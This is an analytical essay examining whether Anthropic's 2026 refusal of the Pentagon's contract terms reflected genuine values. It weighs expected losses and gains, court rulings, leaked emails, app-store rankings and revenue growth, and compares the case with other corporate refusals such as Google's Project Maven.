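Suppose Anthropic's leaders saw an 80% chance of losing $400 million in Pentagon-related revenue, including the contract, and a 20% chance of losing another $3 billion. The expected loss would be $320 million plus $600 million, or $920 million. If they thought the $3 billion loss was only 5% likely, the expected loss would be $470 million. These numbers are invented, but in both cases the contract makes up less than a fifth of the expected loss.

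The real cost was lower than such a calculation suggests, because Anthropic could have sold some of the freed computing power to other customers. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act instead of the label, Anthropic might have kept the revenue and could have said it had no choice. Accepting the Pentagon's terms could also have hurt the company because, as O'Brien and Toropin noted, Amodei could have lost the trust of talented staff who had joined Anthropic because of its promises about safety.

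The government later argued that it feared Anthropic would secretly tamper with Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the penalties by accepting the terms. If so, Anthropic lost less by refusing than it seemed to, because it would have been penalized anyway. But Hegseth had offered a choice between agreeing and being punished, and Anthropic had to decide on that basis. Its expected loss from refusing should therefore include the penalties he threatened, even if the government might have found another reason to impose them.

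### Loss estimates from a company in court

Anthropic gave its largest loss estimates while asking a judge to block the government's measures. A company making that request has to show it faces serious harm, so it has a reason to describe the worst plausible outcome. The estimate of "multiple billions" assumes every restriction takes full effect and lasts. Anthropic's range of 50% to 100% for the Pentagon-related losses also suggests it didn't know how its customers would respond.

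Anthropic had reason to limit any exaggeration of its losses. Customers and investors could read the same declarations, and a company trying to raise money doesn't want to persuade them that its revenue is about to collapse. The government offered no competing estimate, but pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic was growing. Lin gave these little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March, so the growth couldn't show what would have happened if they had stayed in force.

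Judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the losses less weight. In April they declined to suspend the designation in Anthropic's second lawsuit, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That lawsuit concerned Claude's exclusion from the military's supply chain, and Lin had already blocked the wider boycott, so the judges had less harm to consider than she did.

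The declarations also date from after the refusal, so they are evidence of what Anthropic feared once Trump and Hegseth had acted. The threats made on 24 February are better evidence of what it expected on 26 February, and the government doesn't dispute Anthropic's account of the meeting where they were made.

### The private emails

The emails between Amodei and Michael became public on 30 June 2026 as part of one of the lawsuits. The Next Web found Amodei's position consistent throughout. He told Michael that Claude wasn't safe for either use. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled kinds of monitoring that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave.

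In an email on 15 January, Amodei explained that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A month later he wrote that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the legal drafting, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His public statement contained the same two exceptions, the same offer and much the same reasons.

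An outsider can learn more from this consistency than from the public statement alone. Amodei could expect the statement to win Anthropic admirers, but Michael was never going to reward him for holding firm. A company that wanted only the reputation could have refused in public while privately accepting wording that sounded like a prohibition but had no force, since few outsiders would ever see the contract and fewer still could check what happened on classified networks.

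Anthropic claimed the Pentagon had offered it roughly this. It said on 26 February that new language presented as a compromise came with legal terms that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards "at will". If that description is fair, Anthropic turned down a chance to keep both the revenue and much of the credit, which would have strongly tempted a profit-seeking company. But the description is Anthropic's own, and the Pentagon presumably thought its offer was reasonable.

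The earliest emails are the most useful because they predate the news coverage of the dispute. By early 2026 journalists were quoting people familiar with the talks, and both men were complaining about the "noise", so Amodei may have written his later emails knowing they might leak. But the government compiled the court record containing the emails, so Anthropic didn't pick out the ones that made it look good.

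The emails were written to an opponent in a negotiation, and a company that cared only about money might also have repeated the same demand for three months if it thought the Pentagon needed Claude too much to walk away. Hegseth's praise of Claude's "exquisite capabilities" gave some reason to think so. But Anthropic went to court after he carried out his threat, when a company that had been bluffing would have had good reason to accept the original terms.

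Messages among Anthropic's leaders would be more conclusive, because they might show whether anyone proposed conceding, and in exchange for what. The leaked Google emails about Project Maven were internal messages of this kind, but no comparable Anthropic messages about the Pentagon's terms are public.

The Pentagon's private and public statements were less consistent than Anthropic's. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable". Three days later he called the refusal a "cowardly act of corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote a memo on 2 March describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security, then emailed Amodei two days later to say they were close to a deal. Lin took the difference between the memo and the email as evidence that the security reasons were a pretext.

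### The staff memo

Amodei was much angrier in a memo he sent to staff on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties and as OpenAI announced its own agreement. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as lies. He told staff that the administration disfavoured Anthropic because it hadn't supported Trump, because it supported AI regulation, and because it had held to its red lines "with integrity". He also accused Sam Altman of offering "dictator-style praise to Trump", according to Fortune (2026). He apologised after The Information published the memo on 4 March.

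The memo confirms that Amodei described the two exceptions to his staff as a matter of principle. This is weaker evidence than it might appear, because many of them had joined Anthropic for its principles and wanted to hear that it had kept them. His leaked message about Gulf investment was more informative, because it told the same audience something unwelcome.

Amodei's attack on OpenAI in the memo also gives some support to the idea that Anthropic wanted to make a competitor look bad. Hornstein described the dispute in The Information as a mix of a battle over principles and a grudge match. But Amodei wrote the memo after the refusal, and OpenAI hadn't announced its deal when he made the decision. Resentment over losing the work to OpenAI therefore can't explain the position he had been defending to Michael since December.

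The apology is very weak evidence, because Amodei was trying to reach an agreement with the Pentagon when he made it. He would have had reason to apologise whether he regretted the memo or only its publication.

### A narrow refusal

Anthropic was willing to work for the military. In the statement of 26 February, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among national security agencies' uses of Claude, and he wanted that work to continue. He described partly autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, as vital to defending democracies. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical, but that today's AI wasn't reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable.

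The objection to autonomous weapons was therefore largely about timing. Anthropic could drop the objection without changing its values if Claude became reliable enough and the Pentagon had suitable oversight. The company had also entered the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, which suggests it had no general aversion to weapons work. The exception does suggest a value that many engineers share, an unwillingness to supply a product that might kill the wrong people because it doesn't work well enough.

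Even this has a commercial explanation. If Claude misidentified a target and killed civilians, Anthropic could lose far more in reputation and lawsuits than it earned from the work, so a profit-seeking supplier that privately doubted its product would also want to keep it out of weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, agreed with the technical judgment, calling such models "not ready for prime time in national security settings", and especially not for fully autonomous weapons.

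The surveillance exception is better evidence of values. Anthropic had a technical worry about this use, but it objected mainly because Claude would be good at the work. According to the statement, the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A company that cared only about profit would have less reason to object to a lawful use that suited its product so well.

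That exception covers only Americans, and Anthropic supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic values civil liberties in the United States, but not that it values everyone's privacy equally. It also does not show that the company will keep every commitment under pressure, since on the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause training.

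The narrowness of Anthropic's refusal weakens it as evidence in one way and strengthens it in others. Anthropic chose two exceptions that most people would find sympathetic, as a company seeking good publicity might also have done. Standing firm on an unpopular principle would have been more convincing. But the exceptions were in its terms long before Hegseth's demand, so it didn't invent them in response. The Pentagon also made the penalty for keeping two restrictions as severe as the penalty for keeping twenty. A profit-seeking company that had already given up most of its restrictions to keep a customer would normally give up the last two as well, unless it expected to gain more by refusing.

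The restrictions would also have been hard to enforce, because Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude on its systems and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. This made it easier to give in, since Anthropic could have signed and probably never learned of a use it objected to. Its refusal suggests that it cared about what it had agreed to, as well as what it might be blamed for, though a sceptic could say that it was only fighting over the agreement's wording.

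### The Pentagon's account

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wouldn't let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. If Parnell was right about the Pentagon's intentions, accepting the terms would have done little practical harm, and a sincere company would have had less reason to refuse. Anthropic evidently didn't think his assurance was enough, and a later administration could have taken a different view.

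The Pentagon's practical worry was that it might need Anthropic's permission in an emergency. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Claude could help stop, and was outraged by the answer. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A commander can't wait for a phone call while missiles are in the air. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and noted that Michael was describing an offer to relax that policy.

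Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor was Palantir (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use. If the executive had moral doubts, the company didn't act on them, which is further evidence that its position was narrow.

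Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. If anything, this argument is stronger if Anthropic is sincere, because the Pentagon would find it harder to buy the cooperation of a supplier that puts its principles above revenue.

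The claim that the refusal was for show came from the Pentagon officials opposing Anthropic. Besides Hegseth's remark about virtue-signaling, Michael wrote that Anthropic had used the negotiations for public relations. They had some grounds. In January, during the talks, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and weapons, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. But Amodei had been writing about AI safety for years, and the Pentagon was also making its case in public. Parnell had announced the ultimatum on social media before Amodei published his statement, so by then Anthropic had little chance of refusing quietly.

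Hegseth also said that Anthropic's true objective was to "seize veto power" over military operations. This is a different accusation, because a company might give up money to gain power even if it cared little about applause. If that were Anthropic's motive, its refusal would show a desire for control rather than an ethical principle. But Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, which counts against this accusation because Anthropic would have no say over operations that used another company's model.

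Some people with little reason to flatter Anthropic thought it was sincere. Shanahan, whom Google's staff had opposed in 2018, wrote, "They're not trying to play cute here," and said he had more sympathy for Anthropic than he'd had for Google. Altman told CNBC he thought the company really did care about safety. He risked little by saying so, however. Some of his own employees were signing a letter in support of Anthropic at the time, and OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

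### The rulings

Hegseth's determination relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first law, from 2010, concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and doesn't cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

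The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law on 25 September. By two votes to one, it upheld the exclusion of Claude from the military's supply chain under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic could meet this definition by training restrictions into each new version of Claude, even with good motives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted several occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users wanted.

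Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law to stop deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA, a technology industry association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that the government could now use the law to coerce ordinary suppliers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind.

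On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the military and its contractors can't use Claude in the Pentagon's systems, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott. So the first two losses may last, while Anthropic has avoided the main cause of the third.

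Neither court decided whether Anthropic was sincere. Lin examined the government's motives, and the First Amendment would have protected Anthropic's criticism even if the company had made it for publicity. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it didn't investigate them, because it thought the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Neither that remark nor Anthropic's defeat is therefore a finding about the company's sincerity.

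The courts disagreed about why the government penalized Anthropic, which affects how much Anthropic stood to lose by the refusal alone. Lin concluded that the government punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, and that it hadn't shown it would have imposed the same penalties over the contract terms alone. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If Lin is right, a silent refusal might have lost Anthropic only the contract, and its public arguments brought on the larger losses. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about accepting the terms, and nothing in the undisputed account of the meeting suggests that he offered leniency in return for silence. On 26 February, Anthropic had good reason to expect the penalties however politely it refused.

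Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. If the ruling stands, AI companies will have to expect a much harsher penalty for refusing military terms. Accepting those terms would then be weaker evidence that a company lacks principles, since a sincere company might also give in. A refusal would be stronger evidence of principles than before, unless the expected reward for refusing had also risen.

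## The Pentagon dispute: what Anthropic gained, and whether it could have known

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, and two days later Claude was the top free app in Apple's US App Store. By April the company's annualized revenue was more than three times what it had been at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's leaders expected this growth, they may have refused because they would benefit financially, and the refusal would be weak evidence of their values. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much of the growth the refusal caused, and how much of that anyone could have foreseen.

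### The rush to Claude

Most of the consumer figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how many people download and use apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, by its analyst Lee (2026), reports that Claude ranked 124th in the American App Store on 28 January and first on 28 February. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Claude's rank just before the Super Bowl commercials, and Dataconomy gives its ranks in the last week of February.

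| Date in 2026 | Claude's rank | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 124th | Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating |
| Early February | 42nd | Anthropic was about to release its commercials |
| Wednesday 25 February | 6th | Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum the day before |
| Thursday 26 February | 4th | Amodei published the refusal that day |
| Saturday 28 February | 1st | The government had punished Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced its own deal |

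Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, rising 37% on Friday 27 February and another 51% on Saturday. The following week, more than a million people a day signed up, according to a company figure in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Claude became the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

Meanwhile, American removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, nearly quadrupling, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Lee doesn't give the number of removals, but if one user in a thousand normally removed the app each day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

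Card payments are better evidence of lasting interest than downloads, which are free. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* describes an analysis of payments by about 28 million American consumers. New paid subscriptions to Claude rose sharply in the weeks between the first reports of the standoff and Amodei's statement, and former users returned in record numbers in February. Much of the rise therefore came before Anthropic's public refusal.

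Anthropic's reputation also improved among people with no particular reason to like it. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Associated Press it was "applaudable" that a company had stood up to the government. But Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics, said Amodei "caused this mess" because Anthropic had spent years exaggerating what its technology could do, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

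### OpenAI's deal

Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced it would supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network, under a contract worth up to $200 million. Altman said the agreement contained the same core safeguards Anthropic had wanted. It prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also decide what system to build and could add technical protections.

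People disagreed about how much these limits were worth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* called the contract substantially similar to the one the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic, while Amodei had dismissed its safeguards in his memo to staff. Altman's remark that the Pentagon "reflects them in law and policy" may explain the difference. Amodei had objected that some mass surveillance is already legal, and a limit that only follows the law would permit that surveillance. Outsiders have seen only parts of the contract, so they can't be sure that OpenAI's limit works this way.

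Many ChatGPT users reacted right away. Some posted guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude. Others accused OpenAI of opportunism, because Altman had supported Anthropic's position before taking the contract Anthropic had lost. People calling for a boycott also pointed to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made to a pro-Trump political group, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

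On Monday 2 March, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome, but that "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI later amended the agreement.

Altman may well have wanted to calm things down, but a company that only wanted the contract would have given the same explanation. The amendment is weak evidence of OpenAI's values for the same reason that the end of Project Maven was weak evidence of Google's. The amendment came after customers had left and some employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, when a profit-seeking company would also have wanted to improve the terms.

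OpenAI's deal also gave Anthropic's sympathisers a reason to leave OpenAI. Lee dates the deal's effects from Saturday. Claude's American downloads were 37% above Thursday's level on Friday and 107% above it on Saturday. About a third of the two-day increase therefore came before the deal could have made much difference. The rest came on Saturday, the first day of the boycott, though some of it would have happened anyway as more people heard about Anthropic's refusal.

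ChatGPT's downloads fit this account. They rose 14% on Friday, when the news was mainly about Anthropic, and fell 13% on Saturday. The refusal by itself doesn't seem to have driven anyone away from ChatGPT.

In the refusal model, part of this gain belongs in *h* rather than in the reward for seeming sincere. Someone who left ChatGPT out of anger at OpenAI or Trump needed another chatbot, and might have chosen Claude without having any opinion about Amodei's motives. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose 9% that weekend.

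### The growth in business revenue

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, grew quickly before and after the refusal, according to figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hits $30 Billion Run Rate as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*.

| Date | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion |
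| Mid-February 2026 | About $14 billion |
| Early March 2026 | More than $19 billion |
| April 2026 | More than $30 billion |

Anthropic also gained on OpenAI among businesses. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reported that 34.4% of customers of Ramp, an expense management company, were paying for Anthropic's products in April, while 32.3% were paying for OpenAI's. It was the first time Anthropic had led. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that OpenAI's largest customers don't pay by credit card, so Ramp's figures may understate OpenAI's business.

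Anthropic amended its stock market prospectus in November to include third-quarter results. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to a profile by the research firm Sacra. Most revenue still came from businesses. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September.

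### How much the refusal caused

The consumer surge was too small to explain much of Anthropic's revenue growth. Suppose a million people a day signed up for a week, and 5% of them, about the share of ChatGPT users who were paying in 2025, went on to pay $20 a month. They would bring in $84 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by about $11 billion between early March and April, more than 100 times as much.

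The timing of the business growth doesn't suggest that the refusal caused it, either. Annualized revenue grew by roughly 7% a week from the end of December to mid-February, and by roughly 10% a week from then until April. But the faster growth had already begun by early March, at most a week after the refusal. These rates are approximate because the company's revenue figures lack exact dates.

New products better explain Anthropic's growth. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who called Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, the biggest catalyst of that growth. Claude Code's annualized revenue had already passed $2.5 billion in February.

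Anthropic's existing customers also paid it about nine times as much in the year to September as they had a year earlier. Total revenue was up about thirteenfold in the first nine months of 2026. If the two figures are comparable, roughly two-thirds of the revenue came from customers who had chosen Claude well before the dispute. They may have spent more because they admired the refusal, but companies rarely use nine times as much software for that reason.

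Growth then slowed in the third quarter, although the refusal was still widely known. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to model quality, since users disliked several of Anthropic's models at a time when OpenAI's were impressive. If admiration for the company had been driving sales, sales should have depended less on the quality of its latest model.

The refusal probably won Anthropic some business customers. Astral Codex Ten quotes an anonymous Reddit user who managed IT for a mid-sized company and had been choosing between Claude and ChatGPT. The user called the dispute "basically the tipping point", because a company that would walk away from a large contract on principle would probably be careful with customers' data. But the Pentagon's label worried other customers, some of whom may have delayed purchases. Outsiders can't tell whether the dispute raised or lowered Anthropic's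 overall revenue from businesses.

The consumer gain is easier to connect to the dispute, but people disagree about that too. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from another app-measurement firm, credits Claude's rise largely to a better product and advertising campaigns. Claude had been climbing since late January, and its share of daily chatbot users in the United States rose from about 1.5% to nearly 4% in February. The share of users who stopped using it had fallen from 55% in August to 36%. Claude was already doing well, but gradual improvement doesn't explain why downloads doubled between Thursday and Saturday. Most likely, the product and the Super Bowl commercials took Claude into the top ten or close to it, and the dispute took it to first place.

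Even Claude's rank before the refusal is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude had stayed in the top ten since the commercials. But Lee writes that it gained more than 20 places between 22 and 28 February, which would put it outside the top 20 two days before Hegseth's ultimatum. If Lee is right, most of the recovery to sixth place came while the ultimatum was in the news and before Anthropic answered it.

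Comparing countries could isolate the effect better. Claude was much the same product everywhere, but the dispute presumably got more attention in some countries than in others. If sign-ups rose by 150% where newspapers covered it heavily and by 50% where they barely mentioned it, the dispute would account for about 100 percentage points of the larger rise. For businesses, one could compare the share of firms that became paying customers among those that began testing Claude shortly before the refusal and similar firms that began shortly after. Only Anthropic has the records to make these comparisons properly.

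### How long the consumer gain lasted

The gain lasted longer than the news coverage. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites card data from the analysis firm Indagari showing that the number of consumers paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May. The number kept rising after a spike in sign-ups in March.

This doesn't mean that the people who joined in protest stayed. New subscribers attracted by better models could have replaced protesters who left, without changing the total. To find out, one would need to compare how many of the people who joined in the first week of March were still paying in May with the figure for people who joined in January. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new users, although the gap was closing.

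The boycott doesn't seem to have done much lasting harm to ChatGPT, which passed one billion monthly users in May. ChatGPT had been losing US market share since the previous August, mostly to Gemini, so its smaller share after the dispute is weak evidence that the boycott worked.

### What Anthropic could expect on 26 February

Anthropic had good reasons to expect some reward. Its promise to keep ads out of Claude had just shown that a well-publicised principle could attract users. On 20 February, Appfigures noted that daily downloads had stayed above 200,000 since their peak and suggested that this might be the new normal. Anthropic could see its sign-ups and subscriptions every day, and both were rising as the dispute became public. However, it couldn't easily separate the effect of the dispute from that of the commercials and its new model.

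Anthropic also knew that many people were on its side. While the threat was pending, Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that every American company ought to be protesting loudly, and that those that weren't were probably afraid of being next. Most of Anthropic's staff would also have welcomed a refusal.

But the foreseeable reward was probably smaller than the expected loss. Appfigures' estimates implied that the Super Bowl campaign was worth about $100 million a year in extra app revenue, if the increase lasted. In the earlier examples, which used invented numbers, the expected loss from the Pentagon's threats was between $470 million and $920 million. Anthropic would have had to expect a gain nearly five times as large as the Super Bowl campaign's to cover even the lower figure. It might have counted on other benefits, such as keeping its staff, but those would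 have had to be large to make up the difference.

Anthropic also had no precedent to go by, because no American company had ever received the label it was threatened with. The government might have backed down within a day or pursued the company for years.

People who were betting on Anthropic's value didn't expect it to profit from the dispute. Traders on a site called Ventuals could bet on what the company would be worth when it listed on the stock market. When Hegseth announced the designation, their estimate fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. On Polymarket, another betting site, the chance that Anthropic would be valued at $500 billion or more in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

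These traders already knew that Anthropic had refused and that many people admired it for that. They still expected the punishment to hurt the company more than the admiration helped it. Even after Claude reached first place, they valued the company no more highly than before. The bets are imperfect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expected, because the leaders knew more about their business and because prices moved in response to the penalty, not the refusal. But the bets make it hard to argue that refusing was obviously going to bring a large profit.

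Anthropic was also lucky that the penalty was narrow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, thought Hegseth's announcement would have been "corporate murder" if carried out as written, but that the official version wouldn't be very disruptive. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on 5 March that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Microsoft's lawyers agreed that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic outside defence projects. Anthropic had reason to hope the wider boycott was illegal, but it couldn't count on its largest partners to say so within a week.

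OpenAI's deal was the least predictable part. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, so he must have thought another company might take the work. But OpenAI's chief executive had been publicly sympathetic to Anthropic. Anthropic could not have planned on OpenAI, the owner of the most popular chatbot, signing within hours and then admitting that the deal looked bad. If a less popular company had taken the contract a month later, it would have had far fewer users who could delete its app.

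Anthropic could probably have foreseen a moderate gain in users and goodwill, perhaps somewhat larger than the one from the Super Bowl. An observer judging the refusal should subtract that gain from the expected loss. The rest of the surge shouldn't count against Anthropic, because a gain it couldn't foresee can't have been a reason for its decision.

### Staff and investors

The effect on employees was probably easier to foresee than the effect on app users. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel the company wasn't living up to its values (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Accepting the Pentagon's terms would therefore have been costly even for leaders who cared only about profit.

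Suppose 40 researchers would have resigned if Anthropic had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and each departure would have cost the company $5 million in delayed work and recruitment. Refusing would then have saved it $200 million. Google faced the same kind of pressure over Maven. Such pressure makes Anthropic's refusal weaker evidence of its leaders' convictions. It weakens the evidence of the organisation's values less, because the employees who would have resigned are part of the organisation and remain influential as long as Anthropic needs them.

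It is unclear whether the refusal helped Anthropic hire people. Amodei's memo in late February went to more than 2,000 employees, according to The Decoder, and the company had 5,300 by the end of September. But its revenue was also growing enormously, so it could afford to hire thousands of people whether or not they admired the company.

Investors were nervous at first. In early March some of them tried to calm the dispute, which suggests they did not expect it to help the business. But Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May, and by June it had passed OpenAI's. The increase followed revenue growth, most of which had little to do with the Pentagon.

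In October, Anthropic's prospectus still warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't strong evidence that Anthropic privately thought the dispute had hurt it.

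### Later refusals

The windfall doesn't weaken Anthropic's first refusal as evidence, but it can weaken later ones, because other companies now expect a similar reward.

Suppose an offer is worth $400 million, a sincere company would give up $200 million for its principle, and both it and a profit-seeking company expect a reward of at most $300 million for refusing. Only the sincere company would refuse, so a refusal is conclusive evidence that a company is sincere, even if the reward turns out to be $800 million.

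The next company to get such an offer will know about the $800 million. If observers start out 30% confident that the company is sincere, three in seven profit-seeking companies will now refuse, and a refusal will raise observers' confidence to only 50%. If companies come to expect more than about $1.3 billion from refusing, all of them will refuse and observers will learn nothing from it. Rosenstock warned that rewarding a signal makes it less reliable in this way. The customers who switched to Claude may have encouraged better behaviour across the industry while making it harder to tell which companies would behave well without the reward.

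Other companies have also seen the punishment, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld part of it. If the punishment raised the expected cost of refusing from $400 million to $900 million, a profit-seeking company would again accept, even if refusing brought a reward of $800 million. A sincere company would refuse because its principle is worth another $200 million to it, so its refusal would be conclusive evidence of its values.

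So Anthropic's success should reduce confidence most in refusals that nobody can punish. A company that publicly turns down an advertiser or a surveillance start-up can hope for the same public approval without risking its other business. That approval may not come, because part of Anthropic's reward depended on OpenAI taking the contract, and the public may lose interest after the third or fourth such announcement. But the refusal is weaker evidence of the company's values if it expected a reward, even if it never receives one.

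The same applies to Anthropic's own later decisions, since it knows better than anyone how many subscribers it gained. In June, when the government's order led it to shut down its two most powerful models, the conflict again seemed to help it with consumers. By the time Anthropic delayed its next model in November, it had seen subscriptions rise during two public disputes over safety. If it refused the Pentagon's terms again today, with the same contract and penalties at stake, the refusal would be weaker evidence of its values than the first, even if its leaders had the same reasons.

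## Comparing the cases, and how far to change one's mind

The five refusals, or groups of refusals, compared here differ in what the company could expect to lose and gain, the pressure it faced, and what it did afterwards. Most of the amounts below are rough estimates, and the Pentagon figure depends on invented probabilities.

| Refusal | Expected cost | Expected reward | Other pressures | Private evidence | Later conduct |
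|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ends its work on Project Maven, 2018 | About $10 million a year, perhaps far more later | An end to the staff revolt and the bad press | About 4,000 employees had signed a letter | In leaked emails from before the revolt, staff worried about publicity | Dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, signed a classified deal in 2026 |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | A few hundred million dollars in revenue | Favour in Washington and weaker competitors | Its own lobbying for chip export controls | None on the ban, but in a leaked message Amodei put funding ahead of avoiding Gulf money | Closed loopholes, but took Gulf money |
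| Anthropic holds back models, 2022 to 2026 | Tens of millions of dollars for the first Claude, hundreds of millions for the 2026 delay | A reputation for caution and for powerful models | Possible shortage of computing capacity, criticism from safety researchers | None | Sold the first Claude and Fable within months, dropped its pledge to pause |
| Anthropic promises no ads, 2026 | $50 million to $150 million a year | Enough new users to justify Super Bowl airtime | Competition with OpenAI for consumers | None | Has kept the promise so far |
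| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | $470 million to $920 million | Users and goodwill, probably worth less than the cost | Staff who might have resigned | Emails to the Pentagon that match the public position | Sued, and has not accepted the terms |

In every case the company had some selfish reason to refuse. Google's weapons pledge, Anthropic's promise about ads, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons also left the companies room to change their positions.

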